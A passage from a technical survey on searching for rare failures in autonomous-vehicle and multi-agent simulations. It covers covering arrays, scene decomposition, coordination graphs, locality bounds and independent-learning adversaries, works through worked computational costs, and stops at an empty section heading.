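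Testers can instead treat each driver at each step as a separate factor, which gives 400 factors. If a failure depends on only four of these, about 68,500 runs are enough to cover it, compared with 39,100 for four of 20 factors. Having 20 times as many factors requires less than twice as many runs because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of factors. But if two drivers must each brake for two seconds, the failure depends on eight choices, and a covering array needs at least 5.8 million runs.

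Defining whole manoeuvres as options reduces this number. Suppose each driver makes at most one manoeuvre per run, chosen from six types and 20 starting times. Including normal driving, each driver has 121 options. Covering all pairs among 20 drivers then takes between 14,641 and about 217,000 runs, or between five and 75 days on one machine. The tests miss any failure in which a driver has to make two manoeuvres.

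#### Covering the order of events

Some failures depend mainly on the order of events. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduced sequence covering arrays to find such failures. Each test contains every event exactly once, and together the tests include every possible order of any $m$ events, possibly with other events in between.

Two tests are always enough to cover both orders of every pair of events, one with the events in any order and the other with that order reversed. Covering every order of every group of three takes 14 tests for ten events and 42 for eighty. Testing every possible order of all ten events would take 3.6 million. Kuhn and colleagues build the list of tests by generating many random orders, keeping the one that adds the most new sequences, and then adding its reverse. They prove that the number of tests grows logarithmically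 with the number of events.

They used the method on a laptop system with five peripheral devices, where the order of connecting the devices affected whether they worked. Several of the errors they found depended on the order of more than two events, so the two-test list could have missed them.

If ten drivers each brake once, 14 runs can cover every order in which any three of them brake. The method ignores the length of the delay between events, so braking half a second after another driver counts the same as braking five seconds after, although only the shorter delay may cause a crash. It also assumes that each event happens exactly once. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) extended the approach to sequences generated from a model of the system's possible transitions, and Kuhn (2023) proposed tests that cover combinations of values in a series as well as their order.

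### When other agents prevent the failure

When a covering array tests a particular pair of disturbances, it gives the other agents arbitrary ones, which may prevent the failure. Suppose two drivers cause a collision unless one of the other 18 makes the driverless car slow down early. If one of each driver's seven options has this effect, none of the 18 takes that option in only $(6/7)^{18}$, or about 6%, of random joint disturbances. A run that contains the pair needed for the collision will therefore usually end without one.

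A random search then needs about 790 runs on average instead of 49. With 50 drivers it needs about 80,000, because each added driver multiplies the average by 7/6. The number of runs again grows exponentially, although only two drivers have to do anything unusual. The strict interaction order is now $N$, since every other driver must avoid one option. Checking one pair at a time while everyone else drives normally still finds the collision, in at most 9,310 runs for 20 drivers and 60,025 for 50.

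Another collision can also hide the failure. If two other cars crash at step 5 and the run ends, the combinations planned for later steps never occur. Testers then have to schedule those combinations again, or they will count untested combinations as covered.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a possible case of this kind of interference in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. Each of their simulations had one main adversary and ten background vehicles, some of which they also perturbed. The driverless car collided in 80.3% of scenarios with two perturbed background vehicles, 82% with four and 78.1% with six. Liu and colleagues suggest that the six vehicles got in each other's way and that their odd behaviour made the driverless car more cautious. The differences are small, and the researchers did not test this explanation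 separately.

### An unknown interaction order

Testers cannot know in advance how many agents a failure needs. Even if they check every pair and find nothing, a group of three may still cause a crash. The 180-run array for 20 drivers contains at most 52% of the combinations for groups of three, 7.5% for groups of four and 0.15% for groups of six. Klück and colleagues found that their pairwise tests covered 42% of the combinations of three factors, 13% of four and 4% of five. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore recommends using covering arrays to supplement other methods, such as random tests.

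In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues proposed using failure records from similar systems to decide how many factors to test together. If no failure in a long record has needed more than four factors, testers might cover all groups of five. This is harder to justify for interacting agents, because the number that must be tested together may change with the total number of agents. When any agents can cause the failure, groups of three that cause it become more common relative to pairs as agents are added. A record from tests with five cars may therefore be a poor guide to traffic with a hundred.

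In 2023, Klück and colleagues still considered it an open question how many factors need to be tested together for automated driving. NIST now advises covering all groups of five to seven factors in autonomous systems. If each of the 20 drivers counts as one factor with seven options, covering groups of seven takes at least 823,543 runs, or more than nine months on one machine. Even then, the tests could miss a failure that needs eight drivers.

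## Can the search be solved one pair of agents at a time?

Testers can split a scene with four other drivers into four smaller scenes, each with the driverless car and one other driver. The work then grows in proportion to the number of other drivers, because each one adds one small scene. But a collision that requires two other drivers does not occur in any of the small scenes, so testers also need a way to combine and correct the results.

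Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tested this on a simulated car turning left onto a two-lane road. They tried to sample from the failure distribution to get many different failures in realistic proportions, not just the most likely one.

### From failure probabilities to failing runs

Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in a failure if all disturbances follow their ordinary probabilities. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 once a run has ended without a failure. In any other state it is an average over the possible next states,

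$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s_x),$$

where $s_x$ is the state that follows disturbance $x$. A computer can fill in a table of these values by starting from the collisions and working backwards, which is a form of dynamic programming. The table then gives a rule for choosing disturbances:

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s_x)}{v(s)}.$$

Suppose a driver brakes hard with probability 0.01, and the failure probability is 0.5 after braking and 0.001 otherwise. Then $v(s)$ is about 0.006, and the rule makes the driver brake 83% of the time.

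If the table is exact, every run that follows this rule ends in a failure. A run's probability under the rule is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In that product, each $v$ in a numerator cancels the same $v$ in the next denominator, which leaves the run's ordinary probability times $v(\text{last state})/v(\text{first state})$. A run that passes has a last value of 0, so it never occurs under the rule. A run that fails has a last value of 1, so its probability is its ordinary probability divided by the total failure probability, which is the same as in the failure distribution.

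The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects the future and that each disturbance leads to exactly one next state. Driving software that remembers earlier camera images satisfies the first assumption only if its memory is part of the state. Filling in the table also requires a simulator that can start from any state, while AST needs only one that can reset to the beginning.

### Why five cars need a split

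Corso and colleagues described each car by one of 15 positions, one of 15 speeds, one of two lanes and whether its turn signal was on. That makes 900 states per car, 810,000 for two cars and $900^5$ for five. The number of cars includes the driverless car and would include any car that the search does not perturb.

| Other drivers | Entries in one joint table | Entries in separate pair tables |
|---|---|---|
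| 1 | 810,000 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.24 million |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁶² | 16.2 million |

At four bytes per entry, the joint table for five cars would take up about 2.4 million gigabytes, compared with 13 megabytes for the four pair tables.

To combine the pair tables, Corso and colleagues used a weighted average,

$$\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\, v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\, v_i(s),$$

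where $v_i$ is the failure probability in the scene with driver $i$ alone. A small neural network sets the weights, known as attention weights, which add up to 1 and change with the state. If one driver is about to cause a collision, the network can give that driver's table most of the weight. A second network, $v_{\text{base}}$, takes the state of all five cars and learns its own estimate from scratch.

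Both networks learn from runs in the full simulator. The algorithm chooses disturbances with the rule above, using $\tilde v$ in place of $v$. It then adjusts the networks to match the outcomes, reweighted to ordinary probabilities. As the estimate improves, more runs fail, giving the networks more failures to learn from.

### Results for two and five cars

At each 0.18-second step, another driver could slow down or speed up by a medium or large amount, switch the turn signal, change its plan to turn, or do none of these. The probability of doing none of these was 0.976. The table gives the find rate, which is the share of runs in which the driverless car collided. "Uniform" sampling gives all disturbances the same probability.

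| Method | Two cars | Five cars | Multiple of Monte Carlo, two cars | Multiple of Monte Carlo, five cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.8% | 0.11% | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Uniform | 5.0% | 3.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% | 21 | 202 |

Corso and colleagues say that each rate is based on 1,000 runs. However, the error margins for five cars fit about 10,000 runs better, and a rate of 0.11% over 1,000 runs would mean 1.1 failures, which is not a whole number.

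The new method's advantage over Monte Carlo sampling grew about tenfold, mainly because failures under Monte Carlo sampling became seven times rarer. If each driver had added the same independent risk, four drivers would have caused about four times as many failures as one. The number of cars alone can't explain the drop, because the two tests also used different starting positions. The method differed too, as the two-car test used a single table without the neural networks. The results show that the split worked for four perturbed drivers, but two data points from different scenes are weak evidence of how the find rate changes with each added driver.

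Even with two cars, 83% of runs passed. An exact table would make every run fail from any start where a failure is possible. The coarse grid of positions and speeds may explain some of the passes, and some starting positions may not have allowed a collision.

The failures were also more plausible than those from uniform sampling. With five cars, their average log-likelihood was −0.9, compared with −7.4 for uniform sampling and −0.4 for Monte Carlo sampling. These figures seem to be averages per step, since a single medium slowdown has a log-probability of −4.6.

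#### Only one driver acts at a time

Splitting the table does not reduce the number of joint disturbances, and the algorithm must still evaluate all of them at every step to apply the sampling rule. Four drivers with seven options each have 7⁴ = 2,401 joint disturbances. Corso and colleagues therefore let only one driver act per step, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28. For twenty drivers, this restriction would leave 140 instead of 8.0 × 10¹⁶.

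Allowing only one driver to act at each step excludes every failure in which two drivers must act at the same step. With the study's probabilities, two or more of four independent drivers would act together in about 0.3% of steps, and this would happen at least once in 12% of seven-second runs. Drivers can still act one after another, 0.18 seconds apart, which is enough to produce two false turn signals because a signal stays on. But a change in acceleration lasts for only one step, so two drivers who both need to brake for a whole second would have to take turns, and each would brake for only half of that time.

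The five-car result therefore comes from two simplifications. The second changes which failures the search can find, and Corso and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces the complexity of possible failures.

#### Training costs extra

The find rates come from runs after training and do not account for the simulation used in training. Corso and colleagues do not report how many training runs they used, but the number of steps needed to fill the pair tables can be estimated. Trying seven disturbances in each of 810,000 states takes 5.7 million simulated steps per pair, or 22.7 million for four pairs. With five cars, Monte Carlo sampling needs about 900 runs per failure, or roughly 36,000 steps if a run lasts seven seconds. Filling the tables therefore takes as many steps as finding about 620 failures by Monte Carlo sampling, though a step with two cars takes less computation than one with five.

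After training, the method finds a failure every 4.5 runs on average. It suits testers who want thousands of failures from the same scene, but Monte Carlo sampling may be better for those who want only one.

### A failure that no pair contains

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three simulated air taxis, two flying at 110 knots and one at 60. They cannot stop in the air, and they can turn by at most about six degrees per second. From their starting positions, any two could avoid each other if the third were absent. With all three present, they come closer than the safety limit even though each tries to keep its distance, because turning away from one neighbour conflicts with avoiding the other.

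Researchers call such a starting position a "leaky corner". *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* showed in 2016 that pairwise avoidance gives no guarantee when one vehicle has two conflicts at once. Its solution guarantees safety for three vehicles but not for more. According to Choi and colleagues, finding leaky corners without a full analysis of all the agents together is still an open problem.

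Recomputing the safe region for three air taxis instead of two takes far more work. A pair can be described by five variables, which are their relative position in two directions, their relative heading and their two speeds. Three aircraft need nine. With 20 values per variable, the grid grows from 3.2 million points to 512 billion. Choi and colleagues computed the pair's safe region in under an hour, and 160,000 times as much work could take 18 years.

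#### Can learned corrections recover it?

In the air-taxi example, every pair table would give a failure probability of zero if there were no disturbances. Any weighted average of these zeros is also zero, whatever the attention weights are. Only $v_{\text{base}}$, the network that takes all the agents into account, can represent the failure. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead adds a correction to the combined pair solutions, so the result is not limited to an average. That correction must also be learned from examples.

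Examples of failure are easy to get if the aircraft fail without any unusual behaviour, since the first training run from that position ends in a failure, but much harder to get if the failure needs rare disturbances. In the earlier merging example, the driverless car crashes only if the car in front brakes and the car behind accelerates. If each does so independently at the critical moment with probability 0.01, ordinary sampling produces the crash once in 10,000 runs on average. If the pair tables give the same failure probability whatever the two drivers do, the sampling rule reduces to ordinary sampling, and training finds the crash no sooner.

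The pair tables can even make the crash harder to find. Each driver's action, taken alone, increases the distance to the driverless car. If each action halves the failure probability in its driver's table, the rule chooses each about half as often as usual, and the crash occurs once in 40,000 runs. Learned corrections can therefore generalise from a three-agent failure already found in training, but they do little to help find the first one.

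The five-car experiment does not show how well this works in practice. Corso and colleagues did not test their method without the base network. In the failure they illustrate, one driver signals a turn but continues straight, and the driverless car pulls out too early. The same failure could occur in a scene with only that driver and the driverless car.

### Larger groups and choosing whom to perturb

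Testers can cover some three-agent failures by adding a third agent to each small scene. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, used scenes with the driverless car, one other car and one pedestrian, because a car that yields to a pedestrian behaves differently from one on an empty road. Each scene had about 23 million states. They were teaching a car to drive, so for each possible action they used the lowest probability of success across the scenes. Seven other cars and three pedestrians make 21 such scenes, or more if there are also obstacles.

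If each car has 900 states, a scene with two other drivers has 729 million states. Twenty drivers form 190 pairs, so covering every pair takes 139 billion table entries, compared with 16.2 million when each scene has one other driver. The total still grows polynomially with the number of drivers, but each driver added to the small scenes multiplies it by about 900, even before counting the larger number of groups.

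Most recent driving tests avoid searching over every agent by perturbing only a few. Two methods for estimating crash rates did this before 2025. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) and *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) change the probabilities only for critical vehicles at critical moments. The 2024 paper chooses a vehicle's manoeuvre with the same kind of rule as Corso and colleagues.

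Some methods perturb only one vehicle. *CounterScene* (2026) scores the danger between the driverless car and each other road user, then perturbs only the one with the highest score. *ScenePilot* (2026) also uses one adversary, and its collision rate in a left-turn test changed only from 89% to 91% when 30 or 50 ordinary vehicles joined the scene. The attack still works in dense traffic, but the search had to control only one vehicle.

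*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond pairs by adding up to two supporting vehicles to a main adversary. The supporters block the driverless car's escape routes or affect its timing, but only the main adversary may hit it. This covers collisions like the one in the merging example. There are 3,820 ways to choose one adversary and up to two supporters from 20 nearby vehicles, and the number of choices grows with about the cube of the number of vehicles. The method caused a collision in 92.6% of scenes when the driverless car replayed its recorded path. Against three controllers that did not follow a recording, feedback from failed attempts raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

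In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) search for larger interacting groups. They simulate an ordinary run, link each pair of agents that nearly collide, and find groups in which every agent is linked to every other. The agents that appear most often in the riskiest groups become candidates for perturbation. The search can then build a chain in which a distant car disturbs a second car, which disturbs a third, which threatens the driverless car. It found 9% more collisions than the strongest competing method on one dataset and up to 21% more on another. Because the links come from an ordinary run, the method may overlook agents that become dangerous only once they are disturbed.

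Liu and colleagues perturb a chosen subset of the background vehicles in addition to one main adversary. They change each chosen vehicle's path only around its most influential moment.

#### Adding up the risk over pairs

Testers can also calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision in a group by adding the collision probabilities of all its pairs. The chance that at least one pair collides is never more than this sum, a rule called the union bound. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the rule to seven agents, which form 21 pairs. The sum was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% from Monte Carlo sampling.

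In the paper's calculation for ten agents, 45 pairs with a 0.03% probability of collision each would give a bound of 1.35%, above the paper's safety limit of 1%. The paper attributes this to the bound becoming too cautious. But if the pairs collided independently, the true probability of at least one collision would be 1.34%, so nearly all of the increase in the bound would reflect a real increase in risk. The bound becomes too cautious only when several pairs tend to collide in the same runs.

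The bound is valid only if the probability for each pair is correct when the other agents are present. Calculating the probabilities with the other agents absent would give zero for each pair of air taxis in the leaky corner. The verification therefore includes each pair's neighbours, but it can miss effects that pass through more than two links between agents.

### Coordination graphs

If testers know which agents affect each other, they may be able to find the best joint disturbance without listing every possible one. Suppose 20 drones fly in single file, and each affects only the one ahead and the one behind. Closeness to failure is then a sum of 19 terms, each of which depends on two neighbouring drones. A coordination graph represents this sum with a point for each agent and a line between any two that share a term.

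An algorithm called variable elimination starts at one end of the line. For each of the second drone's seven options, it finds the best option for the first drone and records that option and its score. This takes 49 comparisons, after which the algorithm no longer needs to consider the first drone. It repeats this along the line, chooses the best option for the last drone, and looks up the other drones' options in its records. It needs 19 × 49 + 7 = 938 comparisons instead of 8.0 × 10¹⁶. Testers still have to measure the terms, which takes at most 49 runs for each neighbouring pair.

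The amount of computation depends on the order in which agents are removed. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) gives an example with four agents in a line, where the algorithm removes the second one first. The result depends on both of its neighbours, so if all three agents have seven options, this step takes 343 comparisons. The largest number of agents that any intermediate table must cover is called the induced width. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) proves that the time and memory needed grow exponentially with this width. For a line, the width stays the same however many agents there are. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

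The width can be large even when every term is pairwise. If each of the 20 drones affects every other, removing the first one creates a table for the remaining 19, with 1.1 × 10¹⁶ entries. In a 10-by-10 grid where each drone affects only its immediate neighbours, every removal order creates a table for at least ten drones, with at least 282 million entries. The cars around a driverless car are likely to form a dense graph even if they ignore each other, because the driverless car reacts to all of them.

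#### When effects spread over time

Decisions over many steps are harder, because agents that do not affect each other directly can still affect each other through other agents. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of computers in a ring. A working computer has a 95% chance of staying up for another step, or 47.5% if the computer before it has failed. This is a factored decision problem, in which each part's next state depends on only a few other parts. The rules for 20 computers fit in 20 small tables. But each computer's state depends on the starting states of two computers after one step, three after two steps, and eventually all 20, so an exact table of values needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ joint states.

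Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value of a state by a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few parts. Finding the best weights is an optimisation problem with a set of constraints for every joint state. They prove that a method similar to variable elimination can replace this problem with an equivalent one of polynomial size when the graph of dependencies is sparse enough. The exact calculation is still exponential in the treewidth, a measure closely related to induced width (Kveton, 2012, *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs*).

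They solved problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states, about as many as 133 computers have if each is either working or not. Their guarantee covers the choice of weights, not the accuracy of the approximation. A sum of functions that each depend on only two parts cannot exactly represent a failure that occurs only when three particular parts fail together. The method also needs a model of which parts affect which, so it does not work for a complete black box.

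### When influence fades with distance

Testers may be able to ignore distant agents even if everyone is connected. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study networks in which an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent chooses actions from its own state and receives rewards between 0 and $\bar r$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $Q_i$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward. They prove that changing the states and actions of all agents more than $\kappa$ links away changes $Q_i$ by at most

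$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

Influence travels one link per step, so a distant change takes many steps to reach an agent, and by then discounting has made the affected rewards small. An algorithm can therefore learn each agent's values from that agent's neighbourhood alone. Its complexity depends on the number of joint states and actions in the largest neighbourhood, not in the whole network. The proof also assumes that every combination of states and actions within a neighbourhood keeps occurring during training, and it guarantees only an approximate local optimum. If every agent is a neighbour of every other, the complexity is still exponential in $N$.

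With $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the error to 1% of the largest possible value takes 43 links, or 87 agents on a line. If influence halved with each link, six links, or 13 agents, would be enough. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) extends the result to continuous accelerations and to agents that react to their neighbours. Influence can then travel two links per step, which roughly doubles the number of links needed.

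Failure searches usually do not discount later steps, because a collision at step 20 is as bad as one at step 1. In a 20-step run, influence can travel at most 20 links, but on a line of agents that still leaves 41 to consider. Considering fewer is enough only if influence weakens from one agent to the next. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) includes a theorem that gives one condition for this, and *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) still uses that condition.

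Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, prove that a weaker condition is enough. They build a matrix whose entries limit how much a change in one agent's state can alter the probabilities of another agent's next state. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, the error from ignoring agents more than $\kappa$ links away shrinks exponentially with $\kappa$. In their example, agent 1 influences agent 2 but not the other way round, and the matrix is

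$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The older condition fails here because it requires each row to add up to less than 1, and the second row adds up to 1.2. But both eigenvalues are 0.6, so the new theorem applies. The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite and that, given the current state, agents choose their actions and move to their next states independently of one another.

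These theorems are about training agents to cooperate, and their condition may not hold when testers use them to search for failures. The matrix depends partly on how sharply agents react to changes. Chakraborty and colleagues show that influence fades faster when agents behave more randomly, but an adversary may behave less randomly, for example by braking only when a gap has exactly the right size. The condition can then fail during the search even if ordinary traffic satisfies it.

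Rare failures also require a much smaller error in the estimated probability. If influence halves with each link, ignoring agents more than six links away can change the estimate by almost 0.01, which is far too much for a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Reducing the error to one in a million requires including agents up to 19 links away, or 39 agents on a line. Each tenfold drop in the failure probability adds three or four links, or about seven more agents whose joint behaviour the search has to consider.

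## Can adversaries that learn separately avoid the exponential cost?

Testers can give each perturbed agent its own learning algorithm, so the search never has to list joint disturbances. Four adversaries with seven options each then learn four lists of seven values instead of one list of 2,401. Since 2021, theorists have proved that separate learners can reach an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, without the number of runs growing exponentially. However, an equilibrium can be much worse for the tester than the best joint attack.

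### The curse of multiagents

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process used in AST to several decision-makers. It has $S$ possible states and lasts $H$ steps. At each step, all agents see the state and act at the same time, with agent $i$ picking one of $A_i$ actions. Together, these actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives a reward between 0 and 1.

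In a failure search, the players are the perturbed agents and their actions are disturbances. As long as the software of the system under test stays fixed, its reactions are part of how the state changes, so the system is not a player. The same is true of unperturbed cars. Testers can give all the players the same reward, such as 1 if the driverless car crashes and 0 otherwise.

Early algorithms for these games estimated the value of every joint action in every state. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call the resulting exponential growth the curse of multiagents. The best earlier algorithm for more than two players needed on the order of

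$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent could still gain by changing its behaviour alone.

### How V-learning works

In V-learning, each agent keeps three things for every state and step: an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come, a count of visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. The estimates start at the highest possible value, and all actions start out equally likely. At each step $h$ of a run, every agent does the following:

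1. It picks an action using its probabilities for the current state $s$, then observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It adds one to $t$, the number of visits to $s$ at this step.
3. It updates its estimate, capping the result at the most reward that is still possible:
$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)V_h(s) + \alpha_t\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$
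4. It passes the action and the result to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities for that state and step.

The bonus $\beta_t$ makes rarely visited states look better, so the agents explore them. With $H = 20$, the weight $\alpha_t$ is 1 on the first visit, 0.7 on the tenth and 0.175 on the hundredth. V-learning therefore gives recent runs more weight than a plain average, which would use $1/t$.

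A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and observes only the result of the one it picks. V-learning needs a version that works when the results of each option keep changing because the other agents are learning too. This version has low regret, meaning that in the long run it does nearly as well as if it had always chosen the best single option.

None of these steps uses another agent's action. Each agent stores one value for each state and step, whereas the earlier algorithms stored one for each combination of state, step and joint action.

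After training, the agents replay what they did at earlier visits to the same state, and a shared random seed makes them all pick the same visit. This lets them coordinate without communicating during the run. Suppose two cars can trap the driverless car if both brake or if both accelerate. With a shared seed, they can alternate between the two attacks. If they chose separately at random, one would often brake while the other accelerated.

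### Comparing the bounds

Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning needs on the order of $H^5 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ runs, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any one agent has. This bound depends on the number of agents only through a logarithm. Song, Mei and Bai (2021) independently reached the same bound in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*.

Two later algorithms improve on V-learning. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) introduces Q-FTRL, which needs fewer simulated steps but requires a simulator that can start from any state. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) introduces PReBO, which produces adversaries whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and step, so testers can save them as a table.

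The last two columns of the table give the part of each bound that depends on the number of actions, when each driver has seven options. All the bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Bound | Unit | 4 drivers | 20 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier joint method | $H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Runs | 2,401 | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| V-learning | $H^5 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ | Runs | 7 | 7 |
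| Q-FTRL | $H^4 S \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Steps | 28 | 140 |
| PReBO | $H^6 S^2 A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ | Runs | 7 | 7 |

Q-FTRL's bound grows in proportion to the number of drivers, but it is measured in steps instead of runs. For 20 drivers and 20-step runs, it is about a twentieth of V-learning's. Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better when the number of agents is fixed.

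These are worst-case guarantees, more useful for comparing growth rates than for planning a test. With 20 steps, 1,000 states, seven actions and a tolerance of 0.1, V-learning's formula gives 2.2 trillion runs, which would take one machine about two million years at 30 seconds each.

#### The number of states also grows

Learning separately removes the exponential growth in actions but not the growth in states. The bounds treat the number of states, $S$, as given, but in traffic the state includes the position and speed of every car. On the coarse grid that Corso and colleagues used, each car has 900 states, so each added car multiplies $S$ by 900, whether or not the search perturbs that car. V-learning's bound grows by the same factor, and PReBO's by 810,000.

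One remedy is to describe the state with a limited number of features, such as the gaps to nearby cars. Each agent then estimates its future reward as a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state and its own action. Cui and colleagues prove a bound for $N$ agents that is proportional to $N^4 H^{10} d^4/\varepsilon^4$ and does not depend on $S$. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) reduces the $1/\varepsilon^4$ factor to $1/\varepsilon^2$ but adds a factor of $\log S$. If each car has a fixed number of states, $\log S$ grows linearly with the number of cars.

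*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the growth further for simulators that can return to any state already visited, as many video games can. If $d$ stays the same, the bound grows no faster than about the cube of the number of agents. All three results assume that the weighted sum is accurate, or nearly so, for any of a range of strategies the other agents might follow. Without good features, testers may need a separate feature for every combination of state and action, which makes $d$ as large as the original table.

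### Equilibrium and the best joint attack

All the bounds in the table are for reaching a **coarse correlated equilibrium**. This is a joint strategy $\pi$, possibly with shared randomness, in which no agent gains by switching alone to a fixed strategy of its own:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le V_i(\pi) \qquad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other agents' strategies. An agent that switches strategies must choose its new one without seeing the shared random seed. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by switching.

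Low regret leads to this kind of equilibrium. In a one-step game, low regret means that no agent would have gained much by always playing its best single action. Picking a past round at random and replaying it is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Finding the stricter Nash equilibrium, in which agents randomise independently, can require exponentially many runs. Song and colleagues cite a proof that this holds even with one step, two actions per agent and exact rewards.

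#### A team that never finds the failure

Suppose $N$ adversaries each choose one of $k$ actions, and each receives a reward of 1 if they all pick the one correct action and 0 otherwise. If at least two pick a wrong action, no adversary can get the reward by switching alone, so they are at an equilibrium with a reward of zero. This can happen with only two adversaries. With four adversaries and seven actions, 2,376 of the 2,401 joint actions are equilibria of this kind. Of the other 25, one produces the reward, and in the remaining 24 a single adversary is wrong and would gain by switching.

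Choosing at random is nearly an equilibrium too. Four adversaries who pick uniformly earn the reward once in 2,401 rounds on average. If one of them always picked the right action, they would earn it once in 343. That is a gain of only 0.0025 per round, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the adversaries are at an approximate equilibrium before they have learned anything.

Finding the rewarded combination still takes about $k^N/2$ runs on average, because it is the single failing combination from the earlier worst-case bound. This is consistent with V-learning's guarantee, which is only that the adversaries reach an equilibrium. The best attack is an equilibrium, but the adversaries may reach a different one. A single adversary does not have this problem, because if it cannot gain by switching, it is already using the best attack.

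The adversaries in a failure search share a goal, so testers could also treat them as one agent with $k^N$ actions. That agent's optimal strategy would be the best joint attack. But Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of about $H^3 S A/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a single agent with $A$ actions, which grows exponentially with the number of adversaries when $A = k^N$.

Controlling every agent doesn't by itself make an equilibrium the best attack. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies an algorithm that controls every agent, as a tester does, and gives general conditions under which it avoids the curse of multiagents. But the paper too measures success by how much agents could gain by switching strategies.

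#### Better equilibria can be hard to compute

Finding a good equilibrium can take too long even when the rewards of each joint action are easy to calculate. Barman and Ligett (2015) prove in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that computing any coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total reward than the worst one is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

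Their proof starts with a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a target total reward. They give every agent one extra action and set the rewards so that when everyone picks it, no agent gains by switching. This creates a poor equilibrium that is easy to find. A better one exists only if some joint action in the original game reaches the target, so deciding whether a better equilibrium exists solves the original problem.

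### When separate learning finds a good attack

A potential function is a single score that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. Adversaries with a shared reward always have one, because the reward itself is the score. Song and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Nash-CA:

1. Keep all agents' strategies fixed except one, and let that agent learn its best response.
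2. Do this for every agent in turn, each time starting from the same joint strategy.
3. Adopt the change that improves its agent's reward most, if the measured improvement exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. Otherwise, stop.

Each adopted change raises the potential function, which has a maximum, so the algorithm must stop. If the potential lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm takes at most $4/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 40 when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The total number of runs grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product.

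The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, but it may still be a bad attack. In the all-or-nothing game, Nash-CA stops in the first round if two or more adversaries start with a wrong action. A potential function therefore greatly reduces the work needed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case work needed to find the failure. Barman and Ligett's hardness result also holds for games with a potential function.

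#### Smooth games and graded rewards

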